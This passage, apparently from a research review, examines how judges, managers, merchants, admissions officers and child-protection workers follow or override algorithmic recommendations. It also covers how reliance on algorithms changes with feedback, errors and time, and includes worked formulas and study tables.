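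On this evidence, a judge who gave the formula little weight was not showing algorithm aversion, because the formula's recommendations were worse than the judge's own judgment. But the formula recommended cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it, so some of its errors may come from how cautious the county chose to be. The same scores with a more lenient cut-off might have produced better recommendations.

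The trial also involved only one judge. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) point out that this judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. People like to decide similar cases the same way, so a judge who sees a score half the time may largely ignore it, and might respond more if every file contained one. They use mathematical models and simulation to show how this could distort the trial's result, but they have no evidence that it did.

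### Which overrides improve on the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Its advice still influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

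To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

$$\text{effect of discretion} = \text{judge's misconduct rate} - \text{algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate}$$

The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing the 80 lowest-scoring defendants out of 100, and a judge releases the 90 lowest-scoring. The judge has overridden ten recommendations but changed only the cutoff, not the ranking, so the effect is zero. If the judge instead releases some high-scoring defendants and jails some low-scoring ones, the judge's ranking differs from the algorithm's, and the misconduct rates show which ranking predicted better.

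The algorithm's misconduct rate includes people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate it. Because the court's shift system assigned judges to cases almost at random, the researchers could plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, then extend the line to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for different score cut-offs gave them the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each level of leniency.

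An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did no better than if they had released people at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, so the weaker judges were probably not just concentrating on the most serious crimes. Misconduct was 15.9% among the people whom judges released, and the researchers estimate that it would be 14.7% if judges released everyone. Because judges released only 83% of defendants, the total amount of misconduct would still rise. By that estimate, releasing everyone would free 170 more people per 1,000 defendants and increase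 the number of misconduct cases from about 132 to 147.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings such as a threat to a victim. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the worse judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

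The better group consisted of judges whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them may have done worse. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the data could not reliably identify the best individual judges.

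*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fitted short decision rules to some 22,000 bail rulings by 21 magistrates in Houston. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings did not fit any good rule. The researchers read the files for a sample of these rulings and attributed every one to an error in the data, a charge from outside the county or a detail missing from the database. They did not test whether the magistrates were right to rely on these details. Still, an algorithm that uses a wrong criminal record can give bad advice even if its formula is good, and a judge who knows the record is wrong has a good reason to override it.

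The magistrates also disagreed with one another. A single magistrate gave two similar defendants the same outcome 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. If judges vary this much, it is less surprising that the single judge in Dane County beat a formula while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not, since that judge may have been unusually good. The two studies also made different comparisons. The trial tested the county's recommendation with its built-in level of caution, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate.

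### Blame

A judge who releases someone may end up in the news if that person commits a crime. A judge who jails someone harmless seldom faces the same risk, since nobody can show that the person would have behaved. Albright uses this difference to explain why a recommendation might change decisions even when it tells the judge nothing new. In a slightly simplified form of her model, the judge releases a defendant without money bail when

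$$p \le \frac{q\,C_d}{C_m}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the defendant then misbehaves, and $q$ is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail. $C_d$ is the burden on the judge of detaining someone, and $C_m$ is the blame for a release that goes wrong. Suppose $q$ is 0.5, $C_d$ is 2 and $C_m$ is 10. The judge then accepts a risk of up to 10%. If the state recommends release, the judge can share the blame with the state. If that halves $C_m$, the judge will accept a risk of up to 20% without changing their view of the defendant.

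Kentucky's judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the state began to recommend anything, which made it possible to test the effect of the recommendation itself. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, about 90% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose 15 percentage points, from 31% to 46%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

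The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before, so the recommendation did not cause all of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, she finds that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also increased by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk without a score.

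This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have taken the law as a statement of how lenient the state wanted them to be. In another version of the abstract, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in the adverse consequences of certain decisions. She does cite anecdotes in which blame is explicit. Judges in New York City said in court that the law had forced them to release people. After a man out on low bail killed someone, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

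Even with this protection, Kentucky's judges set money bail or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the state recommended neither. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode only 12% of recommendations to release, but the researchers there counted defendants who paid bail as released. How often judges override recommendations also depends on how far those recommendations depart from their usual practice. Before the law, Kentucky's judges released only about a third of defendants without money bail, and the state then recommended such release for nine in ten.

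Fear of blame can also make judges follow advice to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the algorithm more closely did not make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

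### Sentencing and other aims

Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often overrode the score's recommendations and that its effect on sentences declined over time. Judges also tended to be more lenient towards young defendants than the score recommended.

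A judge who wanted only to prevent reoffending would have little reason to be lenient with young defendants, since youth generally raises the predicted risk. But many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and sentencing law lets judges consider what an offender deserves. Leniency toward the young is therefore weak evidence that judges distrust the score. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which is harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against another group may explain this pattern.

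Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly, which was roughly the tradeoff the legislature wanted. These results are tentative because they depend on the assumption that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

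Studies elsewhere also suggest that scores have had modest effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis in which Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 observational studies and found small reductions in jailing and reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in the evidence so far that judges rely on risk scores too much.

### Language models

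A language model could do more for a judge than a score with nine inputs, for example by reading the whole file and answering questions. In Dane County, the researchers tested a language model only as a substitute for the judge, so they did not measure how much weight the judge would have given its advice.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) also tested models instead of judges, looking for two human biases, a tendency to see victims as more moral and a tendency to be swayed by prestige. The models were modestly less biased than people in some respects, but they favoured victims more strongly. Results varied between models and from run to run, and some models occasionally refused to answer. The researchers concluded that these problems limit immediate use in court. Judges would have good reason to discount advice that changed from one day to the next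 on the same case.

### When an override is aversion

Bail in the mid-Atlantic city comes closest to a clear case of algorithm aversion. The law gave judges one main aim, and the algorithm met it better than most judges did, yet they followed their own judgment over the algorithm's in nearly a fifth of cases. As with the radiologists, this does not necessarily mean that they disliked algorithms. A judge who jails someone for having an out-of-state address may respect the score but overestimate how much the address reveals, much as participants in the laboratory experiments overrated their own forecasts.

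These studies also do not show that judges would have treated a person's advice differently, because none of them presented the same recommendation as coming from a person. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is still true, some judges who resist a score may readily follow a human adviser. But a prosecutor may also know facts about the case that a score leaves out, so a fair test would have to base both recommendations on the same information.

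Fear of blame can also lead judges to override advice they believe. A judge who accepts that a defendant is low-risk may still set bail to avoid a scandal. More evidence that the algorithm is accurate would do little to change that decision, but a rule protecting judges who follow its advice might. That rule would also make it easier for judges to follow the algorithm when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

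## Field data on managers, admissions readers and caseworkers

Companies and public agencies keep records of when their staff overrule an algorithm. These staff work under conditions that most laboratory experiments leave out. A hiring manager has met the applicant, whereas laboratory participants who overrated their own insight had only the same facts as the model. Mistakes can cost a firm money or leave a child in danger. Employers also set rules, such as whether an override needs a supervisor's approval.

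Some rules make following the algorithm the default. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms price most products at Zalando, a large European online retailer, while managers monitor the prices and can override them. Where an algorithm only advises, a person still has to make the decision, so ignoring the advice may take no extra effort. Comparisons between staff are harder to interpret than laboratory results, because people who often override the algorithm may differ in other ways from people who rarely do.

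### Hiring managers who overruled a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm then rated them green, yellow or red, using the answers that had best predicted the performance of earlier workers. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

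The study measured success mainly by how long a worker stayed. Half left within 99 days, and the firms paid for training that often took several weeks. The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare nearly 266,000 hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives a gain of about 15%, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its existence.

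The researchers then examined 91,000 hires by 445 managers who had the ratings. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and passed over an applicant with a better rating. Because some groups of applicants offer more opportunities for exceptions than others, they calculated

$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{\text{exceptions made}}{\text{most exceptions possible}}$$

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The manager has chosen the yellow applicant over four green ones, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum is 16, which the manager would reach by hiring both reds over the eight better-rated applicants. The exception rate is 4/16, or 25%. The actual average exception rate was 22%.

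Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for location and applicants' ratings. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, their hires should have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

A simplified version of their model shows how an honest manager can go wrong. Let $g$ be the difference between how long green and yellow applicants stay on average. Let $r$ be the reliability of the manager's impression, from 0 for a worthless one to 1 for a perfect one. Choosing a yellow applicant over an average green one makes sense only if the interview suggests that the yellow applicant will outlast other yellows by more than

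$$\frac{g}{r}$$

Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows. To justify choosing a yellow over a green, the applicant would have to seem likely, based on the interview, to stay at least 24 extra days if the interview's reliability is 0.5, or 48 if it is 0.25. A manager who thinks the reliability is 0.5 when it is really 0.25 will make exceptions for applicants who seem likely to stay an extra 30 or 40 days, and will on average make worse choices.

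The data include hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would wrongly seem to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to limit this problem statistically but could not remove it. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter service to get more productive workers. They had output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

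Even so, the managers may not have disliked the test. NBER describes their primary duty as filling vacancies, and a recruiter under pressure to fill them has less reason to care whether someone leaves after three months. The recruiters were also unlikely to supervise the people they hired, so they may have had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### New products and old ones

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, worked with a car-parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overall, the merchants' overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. But the merchants outperformed the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and did worse on mature and declining products.

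This is likely because a growing product has a short sales history, which is a poor guide to future demand, while a merchant may know why customers have started to buy it. For an older part, the sales history probably reflects most of what the merchant knows, so an override mainly adds error.

A firm that looked only at the average would miss this difference. Suppose an override gains \$5 on a growing product and loses \$3 on any other, and a quarter of overrides are on growing products. The average override then loses \$1. Banning all overrides would avoid that loss, but allowing them only on growing products would also keep the \$5 gains.

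*Automating the B2B Salesperson* supports a similar division of labour in sales between businesses, with an algorithm applying pricing rules consistently and salespeople interpreting details that are hard to put into data. In a field experiment and simulations, the researchers found benefits from combining automated and human pricing.

### Algorithms that people can interpret

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Employees who decided how many of each product to send to each store followed an algorithm less readily when they understood how it worked.

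For half of the decisions, the employees received recommendations from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Employees accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often, although they could not see how it produced them.

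DeStefano and colleagues also conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When a recommendation from the simple model seemed wrong, employees looked for the reason, invented an explanation of what the model had missed and overruled it. The researchers call this *overconfident troubleshooting*. Employees found less to dispute in the complex model's recommendations.

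Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, reports that where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue. Employees may still have had good reason to doubt the simple algorithm, since anyone who knew a holiday was coming could see that three weeks of past sales didn't reflect it.

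The experiment can't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model. The researchers attribute the result to the combination of colleagues' involvement and a model that employees could not question. Employees might have been more resistant to an equally opaque model from an outside supplier.

Following an algorithm's calculation is also different from reading an explanation of its recommendation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged entries to an innovation competition at MIT. Some worked without AI, some received a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some received the recommendation with written reasons. The reasons made the recommendations more persuasive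 without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate. Employees at Tapestry could look for a flaw in a simple formula, whereas these evaluators were given an argument for agreeing. Citations had a similar effect on physicians using a language model.

Explanations may still help some professionals use advice well. In a controlled experiment, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI's recommendations were easier to explain. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. An organization that measures only how often staff accept advice would miss the gain in accuracy.

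### Executives choosing between advisers

Senior managers seem more receptive to AI than the recruiters and merchants were, at least in hypothetical decisions. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. AI-based advice had a more positive effect on the executives' choices than human advice did, and they found it more trustworthy and thought decisions made with it were better. Keding and Meissner attribute this partly to trust in the adviser and partly to a belief that the AI followed a more structured process.

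This is algorithm appreciation, but the word "overreliance" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports. An invented investment has no known outcome, so the experiment can't show that the executives relied on the AI more than they should have. They also risked no money and had no finance director objecting to the recommendation.

Executives can also react very differently to the same advice. In a companion experiment described by the trade publication CIO Dive, Meissner and Keding gave 140 senior US executives an identical AI recommendation about a new technology. The executives differed in whether they would invest and how much.

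Executives may also seem more receptive because they rarely have to give up their own forecasts. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) argue that the usual experiment overstates aversion, because people dislike abandoning a forecast they made themselves, whatever the alternative. Higher-level managers more often choose between forecasts prepared by other people or systems.

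In two experiments, Kotzian and colleagues gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a person and the other from either another person or an algorithm. The practitioners used these to make a forecast for a superior. The researchers found very little algorithm aversion. An explanation made practitioners more likely to use a forecast, but the effect was weak and about the same for human and algorithmic forecasts.

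The remaining aversion arose because practitioners often failed to notice when an algorithm had been more accurate, although they recognised when one human forecaster had been more accurate than another. The algorithm had to outperform the alternative by a much wider margin before they saw it as better. An algorithm's good record may therefore do little to persuade a senior manager unless someone points it out.

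### Two scores for the same college applicant

A selective university has no single measure of a correct admission, whereas a firm can measure profit or length of service. The university admits a class to meet several aims, and reasonable people disagree about how to balance them. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) therefore tested only whether an applicant's chances would change if admissions officers saw a different score.

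The researchers built two models that predicted admission from the same kinds of data, such as grades, courses and essays. They trained one on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in 2022, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. This let them vary the scores without giving applicants false low ones, which would have been unethical.

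| | Applications | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% |

Overall, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not clearly different from zero. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened. It was also absent among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who were much more likely to be admitted.

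Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Officers admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an increase of one point would raise those applicants' chances by a quarter. The result shows that officers did not simply follow the score, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants.

Officers admitted high-scoring applicants far more often than low-scoring ones, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. But the models were trained to predict the university's past decisions, so officers who never looked at the scores would still have admitted high-scoring applicants more often.

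"Uncertainty" in the title refers to disagreement between the two models, which only the researchers could see. Each officer saw one score, with no margin of error and no sign that another model disagreed, so the experiment did not test how people respond when they see how uncertain an algorithm is. If officers had known about the disagreement, they might have given the score even less weight, or more weight in cases where the models agreed.

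The experiment can't show whether the officers largely ignored the score or used it while treating a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Either response would be reasonable, because the university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation. Officers also had letters of recommendation and school reports that the models lacked. No one can say whether departing from the score improved the class, since following it closely would only have reproduced earlier decisions.

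### Child-protection workers

Child-protection agencies must decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, and a wrong decision can lead to a serious injury or an unnecessary intrusion into a family. Lee and colleagues review a 2020 study in which De-Arteaga and colleagues examined how child-welfare hotline workers used a risk score to screen calls. The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

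The study is better evidence that the workers kept using their own judgment, which limited the harm from wrong scores, than that they could detect errors. Workers who ignored the score altogether would also agree with it more often when it was correct. If their own judgment were right three times in four on a yes-or-no question, they would agree with 75% of correct recommendations and only 25% of incorrect ones.

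Research by Cheng and colleagues, also reviewed by Lee and colleagues, suggests another benefit of that judgment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. However, the smaller gap doesn't show whether the workers were more accurate in choosing the children most in need of protection.

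In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial with 4,681 cases, giving child-protection workers access to an algorithm for some decisions about whom to investigate but not for others. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, a direct measure of harm, by 21%. It also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

The workers achieved this without mechanically following the algorithm's predictions. When they had access to it, they shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, which suggests that they combined its information with their own. Counting how often they agreed with the algorithm would therefore have understated its value. However, the random assignment compared workers with and without the algorithm, so it can't directly show whether departing from its predictions helped.

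Supervisors' responses in Northampton County matched the score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Hospital admissions are a stronger measure than reports, because a change in reports may partly reflect who is watching the family.

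### When discretion improves decisions

In these studies, discretion helped most where people knew something relevant that the algorithm didn't. The merchants did well on growing products. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of college advising at Georgia State University, in which about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts the algorithm lacked. But extra information is not enough, because people also have to know how reliable it is. The hiring managers had interviews and résumés and still chose worse candidates when they made more exceptions.

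On a yes-or-no question, overrides improve accuracy only if the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the cases people choose to override. This becomes harder to achieve as the algorithm becomes more accurate. If it is wrong in 10% of all cases, people must pick cases in which it errs more than five times as often as usual. If it is wrong in 2%, they must pick cases in which it errs more than 25 times as often.

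Without additional facts, people may intervene in the wrong cases. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. The hotline workers did the opposite, possibly because a caller's account of a family gave them a way to judge the risk independently of the score.

Decision-makers' goals also affect whether they follow a test score. A recruiter judged on filled vacancies and a firm that wants workers to stay will disagree about some applicants, even if both understand the test well. But an admissions officer who passes over a high-scoring applicant to build a more varied class may be doing what the university wants.

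### Requiring or rewarding adherence

An employer who thinks that staff override too often can forbid overrides, limit them or discourage them. In a 2016 draft, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that firms could hire better workers by limiting managers' discretion. In the later version, they are more cautious and note that their study differs from an experiment that gives discretion to some managers and not others. Managers who choose to overrule the test only rarely may be better judges of applicants than managers who are forbidden to overrule it.

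The car-parts experiment provides more direct evidence because it tested how discretion affected profit. It suggests that requiring merchants to follow the tool would raise profit overall but lower it on growing products. Hoffman and colleagues mention a less drastic policy, a cap on the number of exceptions. Frankel later showed theoretically that a cap is the firm's best choice under certain conditions. A cap works well if managers save their exceptions for the cases they understand best. If their confidence has little to do with their accuracy, the cap will remove good and bad exceptions alike.

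Rewards for adherence raise the same difficulty. Suppose a manager gains $V$ from a good result and a bonus $B$ for following the algorithm. Let $p$ be the chance of success that the manager expects from their own choice, and $q$ the chance they expect from the algorithm's. A manager who cares only about these payments will override when

$$p - q > \frac{B}{V}$$

If a good result is worth 100 and the bonus for following the algorithm is 20, a manager will override it only when they think their own choice is at least 20 percentage points more likely to succeed. The bonus exactly offsets the error of a manager who overrates their own choices by 20 points, but it discourages useful overrides by a manager with sound judgment. Paying only for good results avoids that problem but doesn't correct honest overconfidence, and paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference to how they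 used an AI. Requiring a supervisor's approval also makes overriding harder, though the hotline workers seem to have been willing to seek it when the score was wrong.

Strict rules can also make people feel less responsible. Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jolly and colleagues, which found that people working with algorithms that restricted their autonomy shifted responsibility away from themselves and were more likely to behave unethically. An employer that removes discretion to prevent bad overrides may therefore make workers less likely to object to a bad recommendation.

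Staff may also find ways around the rule. Lee and colleagues describe Brayne and Christin's fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court, where professionals strongly resisted algorithms. When the organizations adopted them, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the work. A company that counts only recorded overrides could then report high adherence even if its staff had moved their own judgment to an earlier stage, such as deciding what information to enter.

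Employers can try persuasion instead. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers who could override an algorithm's price recommendations. The business school IESE's summary of the research identifies two obstacles, reluctance to change and attention to the wrong measure. A manager who watches unsold stock may reject a smaller discount even though slower sales at a higher price would bring in more revenue. IESE advises firms to explain the logic of unfamiliar recommendations and to compare results with those of earlier seasons. Tapestry's experience is a reason for caution about relying on explanations. Comparing results may be more useful, since practitioners in the forecasting experiments often failed to notice that an algorithm had done better.

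## Studies over time: how reliance changes with use

Most experiments end within an hour, so they mainly capture first reactions. With longer use, people can learn from feedback how good an algorithm is. They may also check its output less, and their own skill may fade because they practise less. Researchers have mostly studied these changes separately, and the evidence is strongest for learning from feedback.

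### Learning from feedback

In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 143 students at a German university to forecast 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. Each time, the students could make the forecast themselves or leave it to an algorithm. They knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. A correct forecast earned 50 cents. After every round, the students learned whether the price had risen or fallen, how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

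The students chose the algorithm 25% of the time in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 51% in the last five. Almost all the increase came in the first 20 rounds. Someone who leaves half the forecasts to the algorithm and guesses the rest will be right about 60% of the time, so even experienced students gave up about half of what the algorithm could have added. Every student received the feedback, so the increase could have come from learning, from growing tired of making forecasts, or both.

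Different expectations may explain why reliance rose in this study, while people in other experiments turned away from a model after seeing it err. Filiz and colleagues' students knew the model's error rate from the start, whereas many participants in the other experiments had expected the model to be far more accurate than it was.

In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) also told participants that the algorithm was 70% accurate. Participants had to say whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Without help, they were almost always right on easy trials and did little better than chance on hard ones. Asking for the algorithm's answer took an extra second, so the best strategy was to ask on every hard trial and never on an easy one. The table combines an experiment with 162 participants and a later one with 65, which also paid bonuses for reaching set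 targets.

| | Easy trials | Hard trials |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy in training, without help | about 94% | 53% |
| Algorithm's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Asked for help after practising only easy trials | 8% | 30% |
| Asked for help after practising both kinds | 8% | 40% |
| Later experiment: also saw the algorithm's results after each block | 11% | 47% |
| Later experiment: also told to use it on hard trials | 17% | 56% |

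Participants learned when they needed help, which is close to calibrated reliance. In the later experiment, they asked for help more often on hard trials as time went on, but not on easy ones. Early mistakes by the algorithm did not deter them from asking later. However, they still worked alone on nearly half of the hard trials, even after reading that doing so would make them less accurate. Some told the researchers they wanted to compete with the algorithm. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

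It was unusually easy to learn when to ask for help in the dot task, because the algorithm was as accurate on trials that people found hard as on easier ones. In the study of Barrett's oesophagus, the AI tended to err on the same cases as the endoscopists, so a doctor's uncertainty was a poorer guide to when the AI would help.

Feedback doesn't always increase reliance. Among participants who had practised only easy trials, those who received a summary of their results after each block asked for help on 15% of all trials, compared with 24% for those who did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that participants used the summaries to follow their own progress. Liang and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which people judged from report cards which students had earned honours. People departed from a helpful rule more often when they received feedback.

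Experience with a task may also increase people's confidence in their own judgment. Tse, Hanaki and Mao found in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* that people with experience forecasting share prices relied less on an algorithm than inexperienced people did. The inexperienced people relied about equally on a good algorithm and a poor one.

Personal experience is also a slow way to discover a small difference in accuracy. Let $p_a$ be the share of cases the algorithm gets right and $p_o$ the share the person gets right. If their errors are independent, the number of cases needed before the gap is twice its standard error is roughly

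$$n = \frac{4\,[\,p_a(1-p_a)+p_o(1-p_o)\,]}{(p_a-p_o)^2}$$

It takes about 46 cases to distinguish an algorithm that is right 70% of the time from a person who is right 50% of the time, and about 640 if the algorithm is right 75% of the time and the person 70%. A doctor who reads scans all day could collect that many if someone reported the outcomes, but few people who make rare decisions could.

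People may also rely more on an algorithm they expect to improve. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five paid studies with 1,167 participants, who were more willing to use an algorithm for financial or health tasks when a label described it as learning. This fits the common belief among participants in the earlier experiments that models, unlike humans, don't learn from mistakes.

### Trust after an error

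A single error can lower trust sharply, but the drop may not last. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) asked 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds to consider three rounds of advice from either a human or an algorithm. About a third received good advice throughout. The others received a bad recommendation in the second round and saw that it had lost money, and half of these then read an explanation of what had gone wrong.

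After the error, trust fell by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with the group that had seen no error. By the third round it had recovered in every group.

| | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

Han and Ko conclude that explanations repair trust, because trust rose more between the second and third rounds among people who received one. But trust was almost equal in the two groups that saw an error, both at the start and at the end, so the explanation made little difference to the final level of trust.

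There was also no significant difference between the algorithm and the human adviser in how trust fell or recovered. This is evidence against the idea that people punish a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. Participants rated their trust in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes, and all their choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake.

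### Why people check reliable systems less

Lyell and Coiera's review, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that consistently accurate systems led to more automation bias errors than systems whose accuracy varied. This may be because people can stop looking for a system's mistakes once they trust it.

Suppose, for example, that an analyst checks an AI's summaries against the original documents. At first the analyst checks every summary, but if the first hundred are right, the analyst has spent time checking and found nothing. The analyst then starts checking only one summary in four, and so sees only a quarter of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong in 2% of summaries, the analyst finds mistakes in only 0.5% of all summaries. The AI now looks more accurate than it is, which gives the analyst even less reason to check. When a serious error arrives, the analyst will probably miss it. If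 the AI's accuracy varied, the analyst would keep finding mistakes and so would keep checking.

Checking less can be sensible. Let $e$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ the loss this would prevent and $c$ the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

$$e\,d\,L > c$$

If an undetected error costs 1,000, a check costs 10 and a check catches half of all errors, the analyst should check whenever the chance of an error is above 2%. Skipping the check is reasonable when the chance is 1%, but it becomes dangerous if the analyst doesn't notice that the chance has risen to 10%, perhaps because the AI has moved to an unfamiliar subject.

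The finding also doesn't mean that an unreliable system is safer, because a reliable one makes fewer errors to begin with. Suppose one AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch 60% of the errors, while another is wrong in 1% of cases and its users catch only 20%. Users would miss 4 errors per 100 cases with the first AI and 0.8 with the second.

In an eye-tracking pilot study by Chen and colleagues, mammography readers looked less at cancers that the AI had left unmarked, which is some direct evidence of reduced checking. But the study compared reading with and without AI rather than early with late use, so it can't show whether attention declines further over months of good results.

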